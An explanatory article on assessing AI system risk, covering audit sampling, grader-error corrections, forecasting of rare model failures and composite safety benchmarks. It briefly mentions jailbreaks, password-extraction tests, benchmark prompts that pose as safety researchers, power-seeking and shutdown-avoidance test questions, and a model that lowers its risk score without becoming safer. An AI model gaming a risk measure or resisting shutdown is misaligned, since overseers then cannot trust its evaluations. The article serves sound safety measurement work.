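# Assessing the overall risk of an AI system, alongside audits of its individual decisions

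## Individual decisions and the system as a whole

Assessing the overall risk of an AI system means judging how much harm it is likely to cause across all the decisions it makes in a particular use. Companies and regulators do this alongside the more familiar practice of checking whether a single output, such as a refused loan, a scan marked clear or a refund, was right. The two assessments can give very different results, as a small calculation shows.

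Suppose a system makes 1 million decisions a month, fails once in every 100,000 on average, and harms one person with each failure. Auditors draw 3,000 of the month's decisions at random and examine each one carefully. The chance that their sample contains no failures is 0.99999 to the power of 3,000, or about 97%, even though the system harms about 10 people in an average month. After a year, the auditors have examined 36,000 decisions and still have roughly a 70% chance of having found no failures, while the system has harmed about 120 people. If they do find one failure in a month's sample, the failure rate in that sample is 1 in 3,000, about 33 times the true rate.

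The auditors were right about every decision they read, and a clean sample does put an upper limit on the failure rate, though here a very loose one. They still don't know the total number of failures. That number alone wouldn't show which 10 people were affected or what went wrong for each of them.

### Checking one decision

A *per-decision audit* checks whether a single output, action or case of an AI system was correct, lawful or safe. In one common form, the person affected asks for an explanation or appeals. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) distinguishes the reasons for a particular decision from broader information about how a model behaves. Its example is a person near the model's threshold between yes and no, whom a human might place on the other side because of factors the model didn't consider. Some laws require explanations for certain kinds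 of decision, though lawyers disagree about how much these case-by-case rights achieve.

A person can also review an individual output. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) mentions a child welfare screening tool whose risk scores workers may accept or override. Whether such a review catches anything depends on the reviewer's position. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, lists what reviewers need to step in: information, time, competence, authority and independence. Srivastava also warns of approval steps that reviewers treat as a formality.

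The newest form checks one step taken by an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a payment system. In Srivastava's running example, an agent issues refunds, and a check on the company's server rejects any refund above the limit before money is sent, whatever the model has written. This check can run on every action, so it avoids the sampling problem, at least for failures that a fixed rule can recognise. But it would still pass fifty refunds that are each a dollar under the limit. Only a tally over the day would show those, so Srivastava wants deployers to limit the rate and duration of a failure as well as its size.

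### Risk, and the numbers that stand for it

A *system-level risk assessment* is a judgement of the harm that an AI system is likely to cause in a given use, over all its decisions. *Risk* here combines a scenario (what could go wrong, and for whom), its likelihood, and its severity. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes risk assessment in much the same way, and adds that assessors often score likelihood from the available evidence and their own experience, without a statistical estimate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) has a grid of this type, which crosses frequency ("frequent", "probable", "occasional") with severity classes that range from death or irreversible environmental damage to errors without lasting harm. Such a grid helps people decide which risks to deal with first, but it doesn't provide an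 estimate of how many people each risk will affect.

Exposure determines how many people a given failure rate affects. At 1,000 decisions a month instead of 1 million, the system in the opening example would fail about once in eight years. Exposure also matters because copies of a system share their faults. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) compares one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all choose unsafe actions because of the same flaw. An average can hide failures that happen together. Ten failures every month and 120 failures on a single afternoon give the same yearly total, but an emergency service would regard them as different risks. A system's *risk profile* therefore lists its possible harms, with the likelihood and severity of each and the people exposed to it.

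A failure is also not yet a harm. Srivastava writes the expected loss from one kind of failure, per decision, as

$$E[L_F \mid A] = P(F \mid A)\; P(H \mid F, A)\; E[S \mid H, F, A]$$

where $A$ is the system as deployed, $F$ the failure, $H$ the event that the failure still leads to harm after the safeguards have acted, and $S$ the severity of that harm. The opening example set the middle term to 1. If a safeguard stopped nine failures in ten, the failure rate would stay at 1 in 100,000 and the number of people harmed would fall from 10 a month to one. Each term needs its own evidence, and someone who has measured only how often the model errs has filled in only the first. The formula also leaves out harm that involves no failure, as when a system does exactly what its owner intended or a criminal puts it to use; Srivastava keeps those pathways separate. (He has not tested whether his method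 improves decisions, and says so. The formula is an identity that follows from the definitions, so it does not depend on that.)

*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) treats risk as something that arises when people use a system for a specific decision, not as a property of the software alone. That risk depends on how much weight the output carries relative to other evidence and on the consequences of a wrong decision, including how likely people are to notice the error in time. The same tumour classifier therefore poses a different risk when it gives a radiologist a second opinion than when no radiologist looks at the scan.

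Assessors cannot observe risk directly, so they use *risk indicators*, which are measured quantities, such as a failure rate or a test score, that they take as signs of risk. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) compares this to using height in centimetres as an indicator of a person's size. Height is easy to measure but leaves out a good deal about a person's size.

*Validation* is evidence that an indicator tracks the risk it is meant to measure, chiefly a comparison with what later happened. Piorkowski and colleagues require a risk metric to be reliable (it gives the same value when the system has not changed), valid (it measures the thing of interest) and significant (a difference between two models' values means a real difference in risk). A test can be reliable without being valid, for instance if it consistently counts offensive words in a product whose users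 are harmed by wrong dosages. Evidence of validity is scarce. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of fairness, privacy, transparency and similar qualities from 257 computing papers, and found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Their search ended in early 2024 and nearly half of the measures concern fairness, so the finding does not cover recent tests for dangerous behaviour.

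*Calibration* is narrower and means how closely predicted rates match the rates later observed. If a developer predicts that a failure will occur once in 100,000 conversations, and it then occurs about 10 times in the first million, the prediction was well calibrated. An indicator can be informative but badly calibrated. If a forecaster's estimates are always ten times too low, they still rank systems in the right order. That is enough for choosing between two products, but not for working out how many people to compensate. A test score that is not a rate, such as 71 out of 100, has no calibration until someone states what failure rate it corresponds to.

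### Model, system and organisation

Assessors also have to specify what they are assessing. The *model* is the trained network by itself. The *system* is what people interact with, which Srivastava defines as the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory, safeguards and operating context. The *organisation* is the company that builds or runs the system, including its security, staff and process for deciding what to release.

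*Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that most safety evaluations test models on isolated prompts and responses, although safety in use depends on who is using the system and for what purpose. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in arguing that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without the context in which it operates. That seems too strong for some purposes, since a model that readily explains how to make a nerve agent is worrying even before anyone builds a product on it. But the point holds for estimating harm in a given use, as an imagined case from Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, shows. An employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights,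 an outside service classifies the situation as a crisis, and a language model writes a suitably therapeutic reply. The system has turned ordinary stress into a high-priority case with a formal report on file. Someone who tested only the language model would miss this problem, because the model's reply was kind and competent.

Aviation has long assessed safety at the level of the whole system. Davis and colleagues attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, mainly to failures of integration: Boeing changed and deployed control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter its errors. Aerospace certification requires evidence at the same level as the fault, so system-wide faults require tests of the whole system.

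*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for examining the organisation. It uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part, such as one component tested in isolation. It also considers harm from the internal use or theft of models that a company never releases, which no study of a public product would detect.

Audit terminology is not settled, and one difference causes confusion. *Auditing large language models* (2023) divides audits into governance, model and application audits. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divide them into model-level, system-level and governance-level audits, but by "system-level" they mean an audit of the safeguards around a model (access controls, monitoring and incident response). They acknowledge that such an audit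 can establish whether the company would notice a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safety training) but not how often jailbreaks succeed. It therefore informs the middle term of Srivastava's formula but not the first, and a company could truthfully say it had passed a system-level audit even if no one had estimated how often its system fails.

### What a case shows and what a count shows

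A single case can reveal what caused an error. If the records are good enough, an investigator can trace the chatbot's crisis report to the classifier that triggered it, and someone can then fix the classifier and withdraw the report. The operator also owes the person affected an answer, and telling someone wrongly refused a loan that the system errs only once in 100,000 decisions doesn't give them one.

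A single case cannot show how often an error occurs or how its effects are distributed. Ten harmed people may be scattered across a country, or they may all be patients of one clinic with an unusual scanner, but a reviewer who opens one of the ten files sees an isolated error either way. Change over time is just as hard to see from one case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that many applications run on models that another company maintains and may update without the application owner's control. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

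Assessing a system as a whole also has limits. Neumann and Singh note that anyone who examines an application only from the outside can observe the outcomes but loses sight of how they came about. In practice, overall assessments and audits of individual decisions inform each other. Davis and colleagues cite a method for auditing radiology software in which a radiologist and a data scientist spend hours together reading every case the software got wrong. They use the error count to decide which files to pull, then read those files to learn what to repair.

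### How seldom audits take the assembled system as their object

Davis and colleagues looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system interact with each other, with their surroundings or with other AI systems. Their November 2024 searches for writing on AI audits of any kind, together with 77 documents they already had, produced 4,259 records. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 58. That is few for so wide a search, but 58 out of 4,259 is not the proportion of all AI audits that take this approach, because many of the records were duplicates or off topic. About two thirds of the 58 (65.5%) propose an audit rather than apply an existing one, which leaves around 20. General-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems together account for 29.3% of the 58.

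Even in this selected group, some documents don't assess the system as a whole. One study, presented as an audit of melanoma classification systems, reports only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity. Few of the documents examine qualities specific to a working system: 10.3% check whether the connecting parts are compatible, and 6.9% check who has the authority to oversee or overrule. Rismani and colleagues found a similar pattern in their collection of measures, of which 57.3% target the model and 42.6% its output (a measure can count under both). Davis and colleagues put the share that covers the full system at 3%, and most of those measures concern sustainability, such as total energy use.

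The review drew on academic databases and English-language documents, so it probably undercounts work by companies and their contractors. It also misses anything that has appeared since its search. An integration audit differs from a risk assessment. Confirming that two programs exchange patient records without formatting errors rules out one kind of failure, but it doesn't measure how often the hospital's system harms patients.

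### The kinds of evidence

Evidence about the system as a whole comes from several sources. Auditors can check a random sample of decisions and use it to estimate the failure rate or a limit on it. Test designers can give many systems the same situations and summarize the results as a score, which makes the systems easy to compare but leaves open what the score means in use. Developers can forecast how often a model will misbehave after release, for example by replaying recent real conversations with it, and then count how often it does. Where a system helps to decide about people, researchers can track what happens to those people. Systems in use also produce logs and incident reports, which are only as complete as people's reporting habits. Risk models combine such evidence with expert judgement to estimate expected harm, and overall risk reports give a conclusion based on all the available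 evidence, often in words. These sources differ greatly in how soon events can show them to be wrong. Developers can check a forecast of everyday failures within weeks of release, but it may never be possible to check an estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened.

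## What a sample of audited decisions says about the whole

Audits of individual decisions are evidence about the whole system if auditors choose the decisions at random and count the failures. The easiest count to misread is zero, which is the usual result of the 3,000 monthly checks in the opening example. Auditors can use a short calculation to get an upper limit on the failure rate from a sample with no failures.

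### Zero failures in 3,000 checks

If each decision fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ random checks all come back clean is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 3,000 clean checks the bound is 1 in 1,000, which allows up to 1,000 failures in a month's million decisions. The system in the example causes about 10, so the bound is correct but about a hundred times the true rate. To lower the bound to the true rate, auditors would need 300,000 clean checks, which they would rarely get because a sample that large contains three failures on average. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a driverless car must cover without a crash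 before its record is good evidence of its safety.

The 95% means that auditors who always set their bound this way will set it too low in at most 5% of audits. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system is below the bound. One failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 4.7/$n$, or 1,580 failures in a million. The rule holds only if reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they miss one in five, 3,000 checks that find no failures count as only 2,400, and the bound rises to 1,250 in a million.

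### Reading the risky cases first

Most of a random sample consists of ordinary cases. If 10,000 of the month's million decisions are high-stakes (large refunds, say), a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them. Auditors who use *stratified sampling* divide the decisions into groups beforehand and draw a fixed number from each. Say they read 1,500 high-stakes decisions and find 30 failures, then read 1,500 routine ones and find three. The two failure rates are 2% and 0.2%, and each counts in proportion to its group's share of all decisions:

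$$0.01 \times 2\% + 0.99 \times 0.2\% \approx 0.22\%$$

Simply dividing the 33 failures by the 3,000 checks would give a failure rate of 1.1%, which is five times too high. But stratifying leaves only 1,500 checks for the routine group, so even if none of them found a failure, the rule of three would give an upper limit of nearly 2,000 routine failures a month.

*Risk-weighted sampling* gives each decision its own chance of selection, which is higher where a failure seems more likely or would do more damage. Each failure the audit finds then counts as one divided by that decision's chance of selection, so a failure with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being selected counts as 1,000 failures. Over many audits these estimates average out to the true total, but finding one failure that had a low chance of selection can greatly raise a single estimate. The estimate leaves out any failures among decisions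 that had no chance of selection.

Many audits target particular decisions without a known probability of selecting each one. An auditor who finds 40 bad decisions in 50 complaint files has learned a lot about what goes wrong, but can't tell from those files whether the system fails once in 100 decisions or once in 100,000. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, has the same limitation. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that automated red-teaming finds extreme failures by shifting the tests toward prompts that cause them, so it does not estimate how probable those failures are.

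Researchers can sometimes restore the missing sampling weights. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives a harmful response to a particular request that it nearly always refuses. They used *importance sampling*, an old technique for rare events. They altered the model's internal activations to make it more willing, sampled responses from the altered version, and weighted each harmful one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The same number of responses from the unaltered model would have about a 5% chance of containing even one such failure. The method needs access to the model's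 weights, so an outside auditor of a closed model can't use it.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare, severe responses using only a model's prompts and responses. They start with a random set of prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, generate similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeat. If one in ten of the prompts that reach each of four successive thresholds passes it, the probability of passing all four is 1 in 10,000, although no single step had to estimate anything rarer than one in ten. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce responses of runaway length. But their prompts are strings of tokens selected by a mathematical procedure, and people don't write to chatbots that way. The probabilities allow a fair comparison of two models, but the researchers advise against reading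 them as rates in real use.

### When the reviewer is a machine

Few organisations can pay people to read 300,000 outputs, so many use an automated grader. Its raw count is usually off, and for rare failures it can be off by a large factor. Two numbers describe its mistakes. *Sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of true failures that it flags, and *specificity*, $c$, is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is $r$, the share of outputs it flags is

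$$f = s\,r + (1-c)(1-r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models. (They count correct answers where this example counts failures, which swaps the two error rates.)

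If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 1.2% of outputs, the true failure rate is (0.012 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.002 / 0.79, or about 0.25%. In a million outputs, the grader would raise 12,000 flags, of which about 2,000 would be real failures and nearly 10,000 would be false alarms, and it would miss another 500 failures. The grader is right about 99% of the time, but the share of outputs it flags is almost five times the true failure rate.

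The corrected figure is also sensitive to small changes in the grader's specificity. With a specificity of 99.2%, the same 1.2% of flags would imply a failure rate of about 0.5%, and with 98.8% it would imply zero. To estimate the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check roughly 38,000 acceptable outputs. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty as well as ordinary sampling error. In one of their illustrations, with a weaker grader, about 200 human-labelled examples narrow the interval to ten percentage points. That may be tolerable for a test score, but it is forty times the failure rate in the example. They also suggest a small pilot to find which kind of human label reduces the uncertainty most. For rare failures, it will nearly always be labels on acceptable outputs, because most flags are false alarms.

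A grader's error rates can depend on whose outputs it reads. Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains valid when the mix of outputs changes, provided the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an output is right or wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when that condition fails. The formula's denominator, $s + c - 1$, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology exam questions, it was 0.38 for one grader marking a small model's answers and 0.09 for the same grader marking another model's. Reusing error rates measured on one model to compare models can make analysts confident that the worse model is better, as happened in Fiedler's data. A developer takes the same risk by using last year's error rates to correct the count for a new release.

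### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

An analyst can also skip the two error rates and measure the grader's net error directly. This is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The grader labels a large set of outputs. People label a small random sample, the grader labels that sample too, and the analyst subtracts the average difference. In the notation of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026),

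$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat Y_j - Y_j\right)$$

where $\hat p$ is the grader's failure rate on the large set, $m$ is the number of outputs that people have labelled, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the grader's and the person's verdicts on output $j$ (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise). If the grader flags 8.9% of 100,000 outputs, and in a separate sample of 1,000 it flags 95 where people find 107 failures, it undercounts by 1.2 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 10.1%.

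How much this helps depends on how common the failure is. The same work gives a formula for the estimator's variance. Suppose the true failure rate is 10% and the grader is the one from the last example, which catches 80% of failures and correctly passes 99% of other decisions. Adding its labels to 1,000 human labels cuts the margin of error from about 1.9 percentage points to 1.1. At a true rate of 0.25%, however, the grader's false alarms outnumber the failures, and the combined estimate has about twice the margin of error of the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader's labels a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. At the 0.25% rate, the best weight is about 0.17, and the 100,000 machine labels then add about as much precision as 150 extra human labels.

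Prediction-powered inference can do worse than ordinary methods when there are very few human labels, according to a finding by Eyre and Madras cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). That paper presents a software package for such corrections, and because of this finding the package does not report statistics from a grader with fewer than 15 human labels. Fifteen labels may be enough for a quality score on which half the answers fail, but they would almost certainly include no example of a failure that occurs once in 400 outputs.

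For rare failures, it is often better to sample the outputs the grader flagged and those it passed as separate strata. In the million outputs above, if people read 1,000 of the 12,000 flagged outputs and found that about 17% were real failures, they could estimate fairly precisely that the flagged outputs contain about 2,000 failures. Failures among the outputs the grader passed are harder to estimate. If people read 1,000 of those and found no failures, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be almost 3,000 missed failures among the 988,000 passed outputs.

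### The chance of at least one failure

For a failure so serious that a single occurrence matters, people need to know the chance of at least one over some number of uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the aggregate risk. If use $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, and the uses are independent, then

$$\text{aggregate risk} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

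The product is the chance that every use goes well. For a million uses, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one failure. Angell and colleagues use these figures for a model that answers a million queries a day, and equate the probability of at least one failure with the average number of failures per day. The two are close when both are small, but here they are 0.63 and 1. About 37% of days would have no failures and about 26% would have two or more.

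The formula makes a clean audit look even weaker. An auditor would need about 58 million clean checks to be 95% confident that a million uses carry less than a 5% chance of any failure. In general, each planned use requires about 58 checks, so nobody can establish a claim of this kind by random sampling before release.

Repeating a single request has the same effect. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models. When one of them, Olmo-3-7B, gave only its most probable answer to each request, 0.3% of the answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 17.9% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. However, an automated grader labelled the answers. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, a request that received 10,000 harmless answers would still have a 63%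 chance of at least one flag. An increase is believable, but grader error could account for some of its size.

### Failures with a common cause

The reasoning so far assumes that failures are independent, which is often wrong for copies of a system that share faults. Suppose failures still average one in a million uses but come in bursts of 1,000, each caused by a single faulty update. A million uses then have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a burst, whereas the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. Someone who relied on the formula would overestimate the chance of any failure and miss the risk of 1,000 people being harmed at once.

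A common cause of failure also makes a sample less informative than one of the same size with independent failures. If auditors check 3,000 scans, 100 from each of 30 clinics, and failures depend mostly on a clinic's scanner, they have in effect examined 30 scanners. If all 30 are fine, the rule of three still allows up to one clinic in ten to have a bad one. When failures depend less on the scanner, the effective sample is larger but still far below 3,000. Survey statisticians estimate it by dividing the sample size by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of cases per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. A correlation of 0.1 reduces these 3,000 scans to the equivalent of about 275, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 1%.

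Errors also cluster in time. A random sample of March's decisions can't reveal a fault introduced by an update in April. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) want auditors to monitor systems continuously, using statistics to detect violations of stated limits, because inputs drift after release and users change their behaviour in response to the system. They acknowledge that the true answer to each case may come late or never. The paper is a research proposal and doesn't yet include a trial of such monitoring. Its practical advice is still sound: an estimate needs a date and a stated population of decisions, and it no longer holds when either changes.

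### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

When a failure is too rare to appear in a random sample, the sample can put an upper limit on its rate but can't estimate it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompts, while ten billion prompts after release will contain about a hundred.

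Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, developed the method that later work on this gap builds on. They get more information from each test prompt by estimating how close it came to causing a failure. A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour if it answers that prompt afresh. A test in which every answer was acceptable still yields these probabilities, perhaps one in a billion for most prompts and one in 10,000 for the worst. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability rises at a fairly regular pace as the number of prompts grows.

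They turn each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the tiny values. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly along a straight line:

$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect this. The maxima of many different distributions converge to one of three shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

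Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability near $10^{-2.67}$, or about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 should have one near $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1 in 60. Developers could therefore forecast a prompt that works about once in 60 tries from a test that produced no bad answers.

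To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. They made forecasts from as few as 100 of the prompts and compared them with the results from the much larger remainder. Most of these tests counted one fixed sentence as the "failure", because calculating the probability of a given sentence takes little compute. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The baseline, called the log-normal method, assumed that the scores follow a bell curve. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

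| Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts | Straight-line fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Average error, share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-prompt forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The forecasts reached up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Those for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average, and nothing in a forecast shows whether it is one of these large misses. The forecasts were too low in about a third of cases, compared with half for an unbiased method, so they erred more often on the high side, which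 is safer.

Two further experiments were closer to realistic use. In one, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword instead of a fixed sentence. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, on a smaller set of 10,000 prompts. In the other, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of operating instructions and multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The authors say that a model may not do with real tools what it picks in a multiple-choice question.

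The paper acknowledges that test prompts and later prompts must come from the same distribution, and that ten data points make the line sensitive to luck. The experiments also don't include people who adapt. A user who finds a wording that works will reuse it and share it, so the distribution changes and uses are no longer independent. Angell and colleagues show how much wording can matter. They had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. The original tests used models from 2024 and extrapolated over three orders of magnitude, well short of the gap between a thousand test prompts and billions of daily queries.

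### How the forecasts have held up since

Some later work improves the input to the forecast. Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampled estimate of the probability of any harmful answer, which removed the least realistic part of the original design. They then predicted the worst case among unseen paraphrases and reported a close match, but they used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the other 70%, so they extrapolated by a factor of little more than two. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives another way to estimate the probability of a single rare event, and proposes using such estimates in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

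In the hardest test so far, Schwarzer and Niekum applied the straight-line forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their risk score came from the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts was too low by 1.8 powers of ten for the worst of the next 2,050, only about eight times as many. These are small open models and a mild kind of failure. Even so, a consistent underestimate on real prompts matters more than a slight overestimate on synthetic ones, because a developer would release the model based on the forecast.

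Their analysis separates the sources of forecast error. Chance variation in the top scores tends to raise the forecast. If the tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most dangerous error occurs when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test but appears after release, because the line then describes only the ordinary prompts. Fitting a better curve cannot correct this error if ordinary prompts carry little information about the rare kind.

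Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose to change the model. They fine-tune it so that its worst scores fall on the line that its ordinary scores predict, with a constraint that discourages it from becoming riskier. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training cut the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. Their score covered only the first word of the reply, so they also sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of their 4-billion-parameter models. The untrained model revealed the password in 388 of them, 170 times only after the first word, and the trained model never did.

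## Controlled tests that yield an overall safety score

Failure rates of two products in use are hard to compare because their users differ. A homework helper may fail less often than a chemistry assistant only because children ask it easier questions. Test designers avoid this problem by giving every system the same situations. They usually combine the results into one score or grade, which a buyer can read without studying thousands of responses.

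To produce an overall score, designers must decide which hazards to test, which prompts to write for each, who or what will grade the responses, how much each hazard should count and how to combine the results. Any of these decisions can change which system scores best.

### Combining the results

Suppose a test covers five hazard categories. System A fails on 1% of the prompts in every category. System B fails on 5% in one category and on none in the other four.

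| Rule for combining the categories | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1% | 1% |
| Worst category | 1% | 5% |
| Weighted mean, B's weak category counts ten times as much as each other one | 1% | 3.6% |
| Weighted mean, B's weak category counts a tenth as much as each other one | 1% | 0.12% |

The responses are the same in every row, but the weights change how A and B compare. The plain mean gives them equal scores. If B's weak category is help with weapons, a severity weight of 10 makes B look 3.6 times as risky as A. If it is mild rudeness, a weight of one tenth makes B look one-eighth as risky as A.

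The weighted mean is $\sum_i w_i p_i$, where $p_i$ is the failure rate in category $i$ and $w_i$ is that category's weight. In principle, the right weights make this mean proportional to expected harm. Each weight is then the product of how often that kind of situation arises in use, how often a failure there leads to harm, and how severe the harm is. These quantities differ between a school and a bank, so no single set of weights suits every buyer. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they assume that the product is the same for every category.

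A mean also lets good results in one category offset bad results in another. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes an index that grades models against European legal standards. It lists DeepSeek V4 Pro with scores of 49, 93 and 68 out of 100, which average 70, a "Good" rating, although 49 alone would be rated "Poor". Such offsetting may be common. Recent studies summarised in Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* found that training a model to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. A composite score can therefore stay level while one category gets worse.

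Using the worst category's score as the overall score prevents this, but that score ignores the other categories and is more affected by chance. If a system's true failure rate is 1% in all five categories and each has 1,000 prompts, its worst category will typically show about 14 failures rather than the expected 10.

Some composite scores include factors that have no bearing on the decision. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) describes a case in which a vendor offers airports two equally accurate face recognition systems and charges more for the one with the higher "system operational adequacy" index. That system scores higher because it processes faster, which doesn't help passengers who have to queue anyway.

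### AILuminate and its relative grades

AILuminate is a safety test for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops AI benchmarks. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which MLCommons still listed as its safety test in June 2026. The test covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, weapons of mass destruction, defamation and unqualified professional advice. Contractors wrote 1,000 hidden prompts for each hazard, so defamation counts as much as weapons of mass destruction in the overall grade. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

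The system answers each prompt once, with no follow-up. An automated grader, made up of several models whose identity MLCommons keeps secret, marks each response as violating or acceptable. The share marked as violating is the system's score. MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system, which is the second-best-scoring open model with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The ratio determines every grade except the highest, which requires a score of at most 0.1%.

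MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives results for 15 systems, all built on models from 2024:

| Grade | Violating responses | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all responses | None |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 4, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 9b |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 8, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B |
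| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 2, both Mistral models without a filter |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 1, OLMo 7b |

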